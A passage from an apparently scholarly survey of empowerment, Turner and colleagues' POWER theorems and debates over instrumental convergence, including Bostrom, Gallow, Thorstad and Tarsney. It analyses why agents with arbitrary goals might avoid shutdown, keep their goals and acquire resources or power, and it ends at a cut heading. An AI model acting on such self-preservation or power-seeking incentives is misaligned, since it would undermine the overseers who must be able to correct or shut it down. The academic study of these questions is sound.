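Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, drop the reward and make variety the whole goal. Their agent maximizes the expected value of

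Σ γᵗ [α H(A | s_t) + β H(S′ | s_t, a_t)].

The second term measures how unpredictable the next state is once the action is known. Empowerment subtracts this term, but here it increases the agent's objective if β is positive. The paper suggests that a negative β would give something close to empowerment.

Even with β at zero, the two objectives differ, because path occupancy depends on the number of action sequences and empowerment depends on the number of distinct end points. From the centre of the grid, the robot has 25 two-step action sequences but only 13 end points. From the corner, it has only 6 end points, but still has 25 sequences if moving against a wall counts as an action. In that case, an agent that maximizes path occupancy over two steps would have no preference between the centre and the corner.

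Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the two objectives in simulations. In the first, an agent lived in four connected rooms with a food source in each and died if its energy ran out. The path-occupying agent travelled through all four rooms, while the agent maximizing five-step empowerment kept moving between the middle of a room and a food source. In the second, each agent controlled a cart and pole, and the simulation ended if the pole leaned more than 36 degrees. The path-occupying agent swung the pole from side to side and moved the cart widely, while the agent maximizing three-step empowerment kept the pole nearly upright.

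These comparisons show that the objectives lead to different behaviour, but not that one is better. The path-occupying agent maximizes variety, so we would expect its behaviour to be more varied. It also planned for the long run, while the empowerment agent always moved to the most empowered state within reach.

Unpredictability can also attract a path-occupying agent to places where it has no control. When one room moved the agent at random, the agent spent more time there if β was higher, but less if γ was closer to 1, because an agent that could not move reliably might fail to reach food. The path-occupying agent avoids death because death would end the variety of its behaviour, so it has the same reason as an empowerment maximizer to avoid being shut down. Kiefer argues that its apparently goal-directed behaviour depends on this implicit survival instinct.

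In another simulation, the agent could open a fence that confined a pet. It left the fence open about half the time when β was 0 and almost all the time when β was 1. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism. But the pet moved at random, and the agent gained from the pet's unpredictability, not its welfare.

### Do people seek empowerment?

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle et al., 2023) studied 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with four elements and combine them to create up to 720 objects, which they can use in further combinations. The study measured an object's empowerment by how many new objects it could help to create, a simpler quantity than channel capacity. Players favoured combinations that were likely to work, and also those likely to produce objects with many further uses.

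This preference disappeared in a version of the game without recognisable objects. Players therefore seem to have used everyday knowledge to judge what an object might lead to, instead of learning it only by trial and error.

The results are good evidence that people consider future possibilities, but weaker evidence that they value them for their own sake. A player who wants to discover as many objects as possible has an instrumental reason to create useful ones first. The aim of the game is also to make new things, so it differs from situations in which people must give up something they want in order to keep their options open.

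### Many futures, none of them better

Empowerment does not measure how good an agent's reachable futures are. A robot that can enter any of eight empty rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, while one that can reach only a charger or a workshop has 1 bit. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent maximizing empowerment will not seek out the state people want it to reach if that state has low empowerment.

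Such an agent may also get stuck on something trivial. A dial with 1,000 settings offers almost 10 bits of empowerment, far more than the choice of which way to step on an open grid, so Belikov expects an agent to become fixated on such objects. Two agents that reliably answer each other's messages can also both score highly without achieving anything. Belikov suggests giving agents limited energy, so that they must leave the object to recharge, but this changes the environment rather than the objective.

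Salge and colleagues hypothesized that empowerment would help with a wide range of goals. *The Geometry of Empowerment* partly supports this. Suppose an agent learns a set of skills before it knows its reward function, and then uses the best one. If there are finitely many states and each state's reward is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean zero, the expected reward from the best skill is at least a fixed multiple of the information that the skills carry about future states.

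This guarantees a minimum, but more empowerment does not always mean a higher expected reward. Suppose one robot can choose reliably between two rooms, while another can aim for any of three but reaches the intended one only 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The first has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 0.66. If the goal is unknown and each room's reward is an independent draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the first robot expects 0.56 from its best choice, and the second expects slightly more, 0.59, despite having less empowerment. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), likewise finds that empowerment can miss forms of control that POWER captures.

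*The Geometry of Empowerment* proves that the gap can be much larger if some kinds of reward are more likely than others, because the agent may have great control over things that do not affect its reward. The gap can also be large in continuous worlds. A robot arm that can place a cup at any of 1,000 distinguishable points along one millimetre of a table has almost 10 bits of empowerment, but to someone who just wants the cup on the table, all 1,000 points are equally good.

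## Why most goals favour states with more options

Empowerment is defined without reference to an agent's goals, but researchers worried about advanced AI started from goals and asked whether agents with very different ones would still have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals.

### From drives to theorems

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) presents an early version of the argument. It holds that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot will try to stay on because it can't play chess when switched off, although nobody told it to value survival. It will also seek space, time, energy and matter, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them.

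In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*. Some intermediate goals raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest final goal may not limit how many resources an agent acquires. An agent that only has to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking its count, if it had no better use for them.

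Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to. An agent's reasons to survive or gather resources also depend on its circumstances. Software that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive. An agent that has no easy way to gather resources, or that faces equally capable rivals, may do better not to try.

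Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, express part of the argument mathematically. Their agent acts in a universe divided into regions, some of which may not matter to its goal. Resources give the agent extra actions and never take any away. Suppose the agent can exploit a region it is indifferent to and eventually get back at least the resources it used, as a solar panel returns the energy that went into making it. If the agent's plan leaves those resources idle, exploiting the region does at least as well as leaving it alone. It does better if the best plan for the other regions needs the extra resources.

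This resembles Kreps's condition that a longer menu is at least as good as a shorter one. It does not show how many goals would make the extra resources worth having, which is closer to the question Turner and colleagues asked.

### From visits to POWER

Turner and colleagues describe an agent's options by its *visit distributions*. A visit distribution lists how often the agent will be in each state when it starts in a given state and follows a given policy, with each visit multiplied by γ for every step of delay. In the three-room building with γ = 0.9, a robot that walks from the study to the cellar makes 1 discounted visit to the study, 0.9 to the hall and 8.1 to the cellar. Multiplying these by the rooms' rewards of 1, 0 and 2 and adding the results gives 17.2, the total calculated earlier for this policy.

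The agent's option set at a state s, written F(s), is the set of all visit distributions available from s. From the study, the set has four members: the robot can stay, move to the hall and stay there, walk back and forth between the two, or go to the cellar. From the cellar, the set has only one member. Walking back and forth is never the only best choice, because staying in whichever of the two rooms has the higher reward is at least as good. Options of this kind can be left out of the theorems.

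Write V*(s, γ) for the highest total discounted reward that an agent with reward function R can get from s. Averaging V* over many reward functions gives a rough measure of how well an agent could do from s whatever its goal. But this average includes the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent cannot affect. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because the discounted visits always add up to 1/(1 − γ). POWER corrects both problems:

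POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state. The discount weights on the remaining visits add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ), and the fraction in front rescales that sum to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of reward per step, and it lies between 0 and 1 if all the rewards do.

### Two rooms and a shutdown state

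In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent makes one irreversible choice. It can go left into one room, right into another, or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave. Beyond its entrance, each room has an upper and a lower state, and the agent can move between them. In the right room it can also stay in either state, but in the left room it can stay only in the lower one.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A single draw averages 1/2, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3.

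| State | What the agent can do there | POWER | POWER as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Stay | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Left room, lower state | Stay, or alternate with the upper state | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.58 |
| Right room, lower state | Stay, or move to the upper state and stay there | 2/3 | 0.67 |

An agent that has shut down gets the same reward at every step, so its POWER is 1/2. In the right room, the agent can get the larger of two rewards at every later step, which gives a POWER of 2/3.

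For the left room, let a be the reward in the lower state and b the reward in the upper one. If a is larger, the agent stays and gets a at every step. If b is larger, it alternates between the states, getting b at the next step, then a, and so on, for a weighted average of (b + γa)/(1 + γ). Both cases give [max(a, b) + γa]/(1 + γ), which averages (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). A very short-sighted agent has almost as much POWER here as in the right room, because rewards after the next step count for very little. A far-sighted agent loses more from being unable to stay in the upper state.

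### What "most" means

These figures depend on how the rewards are drawn. If an observer knew that the agent got a reward of 1 for being shut down and 0 for anything else, the shutdown state would have a POWER of 1 and both rooms a POWER of 0. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with rearrangements of itself:

1. Take any reward function, which is a list of numbers, one for each state.
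2. List every reward function that assigns the same numbers to the states in some order. This collection is the function's *orbit*.
3. For each member of the orbit, find which actions are optimal.
4. Count the members for which each action is optimal.

If action a is optimal for at least as many members of every orbit as action b, then a is optimal at least as often as b "for most reward functions". A tie is enough, so "most" can mean exactly half. Turner and colleagues apply the same method to distributions over reward functions to compare the POWER of two states.

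In the simplest case, an agent can reach ten states in which it could stay forever, and one of them is shutdown. The agent cares only about the reward in the state where it ends up, and all ten rewards differ. There are 10! ways to assign the rewards to the states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 9! of them, or one-tenth. In the other nine-tenths of the assignments, the agent does better to avoid shutdown. The same is true of any other single state, because the proof relies only on shutdown being one of ten states where the agent could stay.

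The two rooms need a different argument because the agent can do different things in each. If a reward function makes going left strictly better than going right, swapping the reward of every state in the left room with that of its counterpart in the right room makes going right strictly better. This is because the agent can do everything in the right room that it can do in the left. Each reward function that favours left therefore has a partner in its orbit that favours right, and no two share a partner, so at least as many reward functions in each orbit favour right as favour left.

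Going right is sometimes better. For example, if both upper states have a reward of 1 and all other states have 0, the swap changes nothing, but the agent can stay in the upper state only if it goes right. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1 and γ is close to 1, the probability of being the best choice is about 0.47 for going right, 0.29 for going left and 0.24 for shutting down. The tendency to avoid shutdown is fairly weak here because the agent has few alternatives.

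The count gives every permutation equal weight, but designers choose reward functions for a purpose. Thorstad doubts that such counts reveal much about how a given agent will behave. However, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the idea using similar definitions.

### The theorems and their conditions

The swap argument generalises to *Proposition 6.9*. Write F(a) for the visit distributions available to an agent that takes action a in its present state. F(a) *contains a copy* of F(b) if exchanging some pairs of states turns every visit distribution in F(b) into one in F(a). When it does, two results hold at every γ from 0 to 1:

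- Action a leads to at least as much POWER as b for most distributions of reward, provided that the agent cannot return to its present state after taking b.
- Action a is optimal at least as often as b for most reward functions, provided that the agent can reach the states that follow a or b only by taking one of those actions now, or an action with the same effects.

If action a also offers an option outside the copy that is uniquely best for some reward function, the reverse statements are false for γ strictly between 0 and 1, so a has a strict advantage. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies for a robot crossing a room will therefore tend not to break a vase immediately, since the robot cannot put it back together.

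Exact copies are uncommon in realistic environments. The other main results need less symmetry, but they apply only to an agent at the limit γ = 1, which maximizes its average reward over an endless future. Rewards the agent collects before settling into a long-run pattern don't affect that average. Only the pattern matters, meaning the share of time the agent ends up spending in each state, which Turner and colleagues call a recurrent state distribution. The two-room example has six such patterns: staying in shutdown, staying in one of the three other states where that is possible, and alternating between the two states of either room.

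*Theorem 6.13* concerns two sets of long-run patterns, D and D′, that the agent can reach. Suppose D contains a copy of D′, and no pattern in either set shares a state with a pattern outside both sets that could be uniquely best. Then, for most reward functions, D contains an optimal pattern at least as often as D′ does. Again, the reverse is false if D has a pattern outside the copy that could be uniquely best.

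Corollary 6.14 applies this to single resting states. If an agent can reach at least two states where it could stay forever, then for most reward functions, ending up in some other pattern is optimal at least as often as staying in any given one of them. With three or more such states, the reverse is false. A robot that maximises average reward will therefore tend not to idle forever at any given spot in a room, though it may pass through that spot. It cannot leave shutdown, so it has to avoid shutdown to end up anywhere else. In Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of patterns within reach. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to stay alive, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

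Only some of these results are known to carry over to an agent with γ slightly below 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work.

A low discount factor γ can change the result. Suppose shutdown is one step away and the other nine resting states lie beyond a shared corridor. An agent with γ close to 0 compares only the shutdown state with the first cell of the corridor, and each is better for half of the permutations. At γ = 1, shutdown is best for only one in ten permutations.

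When γ is close to 1, a move changes POWER substantially only if the agent cannot quickly undo it. If two states can each reach the other in one step and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The robot in the three-room building would see little change in POWER when moving between the study and the hall, but would lose a lot by entering the cellar.

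Turner and colleagues also conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The theorems do not prove this, because their environment contains no other agents with their own goals.

### When gaining POWER is a detour

An optimal agent does not always move to the state with the most POWER. Suppose a robot in a lobby can enter room A or room B. It can stay in any room or move from A to B and from B to C, but it can never go back. Entering A keeps all three rooms within reach, while entering B gives up A. If each room's reward is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, then as γ approaches 1, the POWER of A approaches 3/4, the average of the best of three draws, and that of B approaches 2/3, the average of the best of two.

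But the robot can plan using its own reward function. It should enter A only if A has the highest reward, which is true for one third of permutations. For the other two thirds, it should go to B or C, and visiting A first would only delay it. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample with the same figures. POWER depends on how much an agent could achieve on average, whereas whether an action is optimal for most goals depends on how often it beats the alternatives, not on the size of the difference.

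The two agree at a fork where the actions lead to entirely separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues expect such forks to be reasonably common where actions are irreversible. The robot's choice in the lobby is not such a fork, because the robot can reach B and C either way.

### Agents that do not find the best policy

Real agents rarely find an optimal policy. For example, one possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but its existence hardly gives a person the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore also define POWER relative to the policies an agent would actually come up with.

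In one example, an agent can go left towards two final states or right towards three, but two of those on the right each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. If rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and γ = 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once the agent knows how to reach both states on the left and the easy one on the right, and to 5/6 if it also finds the two hard ones. Until it finds those two, it has more usable options on the left, although the right has more POWER under the original definition.

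*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the permutation argument to agents that do not optimise. Suppose Pac-Man can either die at once or survive and end up with an apple or a cherry. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six permutations. The table shows how many of these make survival or death more likely under different decision rules.

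| Decision rule | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick the worst outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick at random, strongly favouring higher utilities | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Pick any outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always walk into the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

All the rules except the last are *retargetable* from death to survival. In its simple form, this means one fixed permutation turns every utility function that makes death more likely into one that makes survival more likely. So each utility function that favours death has its own counterpart that favours survival, as with the two rooms.

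If n different permutations each turn goals that favour death into goals that favour survival, and no two produce the same result, then at least n times as many members of each orbit favour survival as favour death. In the ten-state example, n is 9, because the reward for shutdown can be swapped with the reward for any of the other nine states. This settled whether a larger surplus of options guarantees a stronger tendency, which Turner and colleagues had left open. Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, when the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller one.

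The result depends on whether utilities are assigned to actions or to final outcomes. The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* offers five first moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the player will die after any of the other four. If utilities are assigned to the moves, climbing down is best for only one in five permutations of the utilities. If they are assigned to final outcomes, climbing down is best for most permutations, because it leaves many more outcomes within reach. A preference for the larger set is therefore a preference for survival only if the agent chooses by long-term consequences.

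A learning algorithm must also be able to find those consequences. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of the game, so no reward placed outside that room could change its behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable, because a method useful for many tasks must produce different behaviour for different rewards. Whether trained agents come to prefer control is a separate question.

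### Whose uncertainty?

POWER averages the best achievable value over many reward functions, much as Kreps's formula adds up the value of the best option over possible tastes. But Kreps's diner does not know what they will want, so they have a reason to choose the longer menu. In the theorems, the agent knows its reward function from the start, and only the observer is uncertain. An agent whose reward is highest in the shutdown state therefore gains nothing by keeping other options open, even though most other reward functions would make shutdown a bad choice.

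If the robot in the lobby knows its reward function, it should go straight to B in two cases out of three. If it will learn its reward function only after leaving the lobby, it is in the diner's position and should enter A, which is worth 3/4 on average, compared with 2/3 for B. So a state's POWER is a good guide to what an agent should do when the agent is as uncertain about its reward function as the observer is. Otherwise, POWER describes what agents with various goals could achieve from that state, and the permutation count shows how many of them would go there.

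### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

Sometimes empowerment gives no satisfactory score for any number of steps ahead. Suppose a robot must return to a hub after each visit to one of two rooms. Starting from the hub, it can be in either room after an odd number of steps but only in the hub after an even number, so the hub's empowerment alternates between 1 bit and 0 however far ahead one looks. The hub's POWER, by contrast, approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because the robot spends half its time in the hub and half in the better room. Turner and colleagues give a case of this kind.

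Turner and colleagues also describe two environments with equal empowerment, although one gives the agent more control. In both, the agent passes through one of two black rooms and then one of two red rooms. The choice of black room determines the red room in the first environment, while the agent chooses each separately in the second. Either way, it can reach two rooms after one step and two after the next, so empowerment is 1 bit at both horizons. But if each room's reward is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the best undiscounted total for the two visits averages 1.33 with separate choices and 1.23 with linked ones. POWER is higher with separate choices for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues note that one could adapt empowerment to such cases by measuring information about whole paths instead of single later states.

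*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) considers a person who tends to choose better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. If the person's possible goals are spread evenly over the states and every state is reachable, then over a long enough horizon their effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the square of their average reward across those goals.

POWER does not by itself solve the problem of the robot arm and the cup. If each of the 1,000 points on the table has its own independent reward between 0 and 1, the highest reward averages 0.999, so the arm has almost the highest possible POWER. If all the points share one reward, because nobody minds where on the table the cup stands, that reward averages 0.5. Someone has to decide which of these distributions describes the goals that matter.

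## How far this tendency predicts what an agent will do

The theorems about POWER concern most reward functions, but people worried about advanced AI want to predict what one particular agent will do. They usually do this in three steps, each of which needs assumptions that are not in the theorems. They reason that more options are useful for most goals, so an agent whose goals nobody knows will probably choose to have more options, and it will therefore try to take control away from people.

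### Useful, pursued and pursued at any cost

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence treats the usefulness of something to agents as a reason to expect them to pursue it. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) rejects this inference. Being a billionaire would help Gallow do many things, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take a lot of time and might fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to gather resources on the way. Saying that an agent "will be incentivised" to gain power blurs the difference, because it can mean either that power would be useful to the agent or that it would be rational for the agent to pursue it.

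A more capable agent would need less time and energy to gather the same resources, whatever it wanted them for. This gives some support to the view that a superintelligent agent could gain power so easily that it would hardly ever be worth going without. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever an agent does not want, so this view assumes something about the agent's desires.

Even the claim that more options are useful can be questioned. Gallow notes that choosing from a longer menu takes more effort and that having more options can make others resentful. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the claim also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, such as making it more likely to be achieved. It argues that the existing accounts do not support any dangerous form of instrumental convergence.

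Thorstad separates three claims that arguments about AI risk often treat as one:

- *Goal Realization*: some things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they are likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

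Most people pursue money, but almost nobody seeks to rule the world, partly because most people find the idea unappealing. An agent may have several goals, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that predicting self-preservation therefore requires an account of how agents balance conflicting goals.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also requires agents whose goals are badly wrong, not just slightly wrong. Thorstad's example of a slight error is a system that values people drinking green tea a little too much. A dangerous agent would have to care far too little about the harm of disempowering people, or care so much about something else that the amount it could achieve would outweigh that harm.

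### What random desires favour

Gallow tests the second step by supposing that nobody knows anything about an agent's desires. The model assigns each possible course of history a number for how much the agent wants it. These numbers are independent random draws with the same average, and each is equally likely to fall a given amount above or below that average. The agent then chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

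If an agent's desires are drawn at random and it has only two acts to choose from, it is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they lead to. Gallow's proof pairs every possible agent with one whose desires differ from the average by the same amounts in the opposite direction. Because the draws are symmetric, the two agents are equally likely, and if one prefers act A, the other prefers act B. So if an agent must either acquire a technology or leave it alone, with no further choices afterwards, random desires are no more likely to favour acquiring it than leaving it alone.

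With three or more acts, a bias toward acts that leave less to chance can appear. Suppose one act has a certain outcome, while each of two others leads to one of two outcomes with equal chances, and all five outcomes are different. If the desires for these outcomes are drawn from a bell curve, the certain act is best 37% of the time and each of the others 32%. The value of each uncertain act is an average of two desires, which tends to be less extreme than a single desire, so the certain act is more likely to be either the best or the worst of the three. Gallow proves that, with bell-curve desires, an act's chance of being best rises with the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes, a measure of how little the act leaves to chance.

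This does not obviously favour any of the goals on Bostrom's list. An agent that makes itself more intelligent may be less able to predict what it will do next. A future without people might be more predictable, but a plan to get rid of them would depend on how they responded, which could leave a lot to chance.

These results assume that the description of an outcome includes the act that produced it. Gallow thinks this is right for real decisions, because an agent that wants to calculate digits of π may dislike any interruption, including one to gather resources. Under this assumption, each of n available acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being best, so none can be ruled out. With three acts, that minimum is 25%.

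### Take or wait

A bias towards more choices appears once the agent makes several decisions in a row. In Gallow's "Take or Wait?" case, an agent sees a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are five prizes and each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The agent takes the first prize only if that is its favourite, so it waits on the first day 80% of the time.

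The explanation depends on how the agent plans. A *resolute* agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. It has five plans to choose from, one for each prize, and four of them begin with waiting. A *sophisticated* agent decides again each day, taking into account what it expects to choose later, so on the first day it compares the first prize with the best of the other four. It prefers the first prize to any given one of the others half the time, but to all four only one time in five.

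Both agents wait equally often here, but they can act differently when an agent would later have reason to abandon its plan. In another of Gallow's cases, an agent wants only paperclips and follows evidential decision theory. A perfectly reliable predictor has already given it 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would later hand one back, and nothing otherwise. The agent can first pay 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. If it learns the prediction, it will have no reason to hand anything back. A sophisticated agent foresees this, pays to stay ignorant and ends with 9 paperclips. A resolute agent refuses to pay, hands back one paperclip as planned and ends with 99. An agent that can bind itself to its plan in advance can do as well as the resolute one.

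Comparing one outcome with the best of several also favours keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between prizes a and b. If it keeps its desires, it can have whichever it now prefers, but if it changes them, it will certainly choose a. The agent may care about the change itself, so getting a after changing may be worth more or less to it than getting a without changing. It is therefore comparing the better of two outcomes with a third. If the values it assigns to the three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

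*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) denies that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning it doesn't mean failing to pursue a goal the agent still has. The objection has less force against Gallow's example, which assumes that the agent chooses whatever its present desires rate highest. It does show that the result depends on that assumption as well as on the idea that agents take the means to their ends.

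### Why more choices need not mean survival

Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that a bias towards more choices is not a bias towards staying alive. An agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin by playing, so a resolute agent that is equally likely to pick any plan will probably play.

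Suppose the game has at most two rounds. It can end in five ways: the agent stops at once, dies in the first round, survives the first round and stops, dies in the second round, or survives both. If we draw the agent's desire for each ending independently from the same bell curve, it plays the first round 64% of the time, although playing leaves more to chance. This percentage rises if the game allows more rounds.

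The example works because random desires are as likely to favour death as any other ending, and because the safe option offers no further choices. In many real situations, dying ends an agent's choices, so the same bias towards having more choices favours survival. Gallow accepts that this can happen but holds that one has to examine the particular decision to find out whether it does. A future without people, for instance, might involve fewer choices for the agent, since dealing with others requires many decisions.

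A reader of a draft of *Instrumental Divergence* objected that gaining control early would be worthwhile for the vast majority of random goals, because the agent could use that control later. The result about pairs is consistent with this. In "Take or Wait?", the agent is equally likely to prefer taking the first prize or waiting for the second, yet it waits 80% of the time. Similarly, whether an agent will acquire a technology depends on all the plans that begin with acquiring it, so comparing two complete plans is not enough to predict what it will do.

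In reply, Gallow accepted that there may be more plans of this kind but noted that they also tend to leave more to chance, and did not know which bias would be stronger. To see how the two combine, suppose each of the four later prizes is replaced with a lottery among four new prizes. If desires come from a bell curve, the agent then waits 69% of the time instead of 80%. With only one prize available on the first day, this figure can never fall below half, however unpredictable the later options are. But if the agent could choose among four certain prizes on the first day, it would usually take one rather than wait for the lotteries. So the objection holds in some environments, but it does not establish a general tendency to seek control.

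The size of the bias also matters. Gallow uses "bias" to mean only that an agent with N choices makes a certain one more than 1/N of the time. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still unlikely to say either. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney replies that precise odds may matter little, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

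### Four ways of having more power

Tarsney partly defends the idea that agents tend to seek power, using weaker assumptions than Gallow's. The agent faces a finite series of choices and chance events with at least three possible outcomes. Each strategy gives a *lottery*, a list of probabilities for the outcomes. The agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

Tarsney treats the agent's utilities as unknown and assumes that swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely utility function, that every region of possible utility functions has some probability, and that the agent almost certainly cares which outcome occurs. The utilities need not be independent. Tarsney then considers four definitions of having more power and proves how an agent with random utilities would choose between more and less power.

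| Definition | What the more powerful position offers | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All the lotteries of the weaker position, and others | More likely to choose more power |
| Interiority | All the lotteries of the weaker position, with room to adjust each in every direction | Chooses more power with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely to choose more power, but sometimes no more likely |
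| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | More likely to choose more power |

When one set of lotteries contains another, as with Kreps's menus, an agent is never worse off choosing from the larger set. Each extra lottery is also better than everything in the smaller set under some utility functions.

Interiority is stronger. Suppose a robot can give any one of three outcomes a probability of 0.5, leaving 0.25 for each of the others. Better equipment would let it raise the chosen outcome to 0.8, leaving 0.1 for each of the others. The equipment makes the robot's favorite outcome more likely, whichever one that is, so the robot will want the equipment unless it is indifferent among all three. If it values only one outcome, it would accept up to a 37.5% risk of ending up with nothing in order to get the equipment, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is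 its chance without the equipment.

Permuted inclusion can compare positions that lead to different outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do by exchanging states, but it can fail to predict a choice. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up leads to a lottery that gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Exchanging the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. Yet the agent is equally likely to go up or down, because it goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second, and these preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery matters only to agents that would go down anyway. Permuted interiority avoids this problem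 by requiring room for improvement in every direction.

These definitions cover several of the goals on Bostrom's list, with some idealisation. If an agent could stay alive, do nothing and get the same lottery it would get by dying, then staying alive leaves it that lottery and usually others. Free information never removes a lottery either, because the agent can ignore what it learns, as in Good's theorem. Money or energy that helps with every possible aim gives power in the sense of interiority.

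Tarsney's conclusion about survival is consistent with the roulette game. In that game, the safe option leads to a single outcome, so an agent that takes it cannot reproduce the lotteries it could get by playing. Real choices are often like this, because gaining one option means giving up another. Tarsney accepts that inclusion and interiority will rarely, if ever, hold exactly between an agent's real alternatives.

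### Why no complete ranking works

Tarsney proves that, without further assumptions about an agent's random utilities, no score can rank every pair of positions and predict which one the agent is more likely to choose.

Suppose there are four outcomes and an agent must choose between two powers. The power to exclude lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The power to favour lets it give one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the other three. An easily pleased agent values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0.

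| | Easily pleased agent | Agent that is hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Power to exclude | 1 | 1/3 |
| Power to favour | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent rules out the only outcome it dislikes. If the other agent ruled out an outcome it dislikes, it would still have only a one-in-three chance of getting the outcome it wants, so it does better by making the outcome it wants more likely.

In each case, any of the four outcomes may be equally likely to be the agent's exceptional one. These cases treat all outcomes alike, as Tarsney's assumptions require, but they rule out most utility functions. Giving every other kind of utility function a tiny probability fixes this and barely changes the predictions. An observer who ranks exclusion above favouring will then be wrong about agents that are hard to please, and one with the opposite ranking will be wrong about easily pleased agents. Calling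 the two powers equal doesn't help, because each kind of agent is more likely to choose one than the other.

For any four utilities w ≤ x ≤ y ≤ z, the power to exclude is worth (x + y + z)/3 and the power to favour is worth z/2 + (w + x + y)/6. The difference is (x + y − w − z)/6, so the agent prefers exclusion if the two middle outcomes together are worth more than the best and worst together. The number of lotteries the agent can choose from is not enough to determine which power it prefers.

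Tarsney considers a score that finds the highest probability the agent could give each set of outcomes, then averages these probabilities. Both powers score about 0.65. They also tie, at 0.6, if we instead average the best achievable utility, as POWER does with reward, and draw the four utilities independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. POWER can rank any two states, but only after someone has chosen a distribution of goals.

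### When almost complete control is within reach

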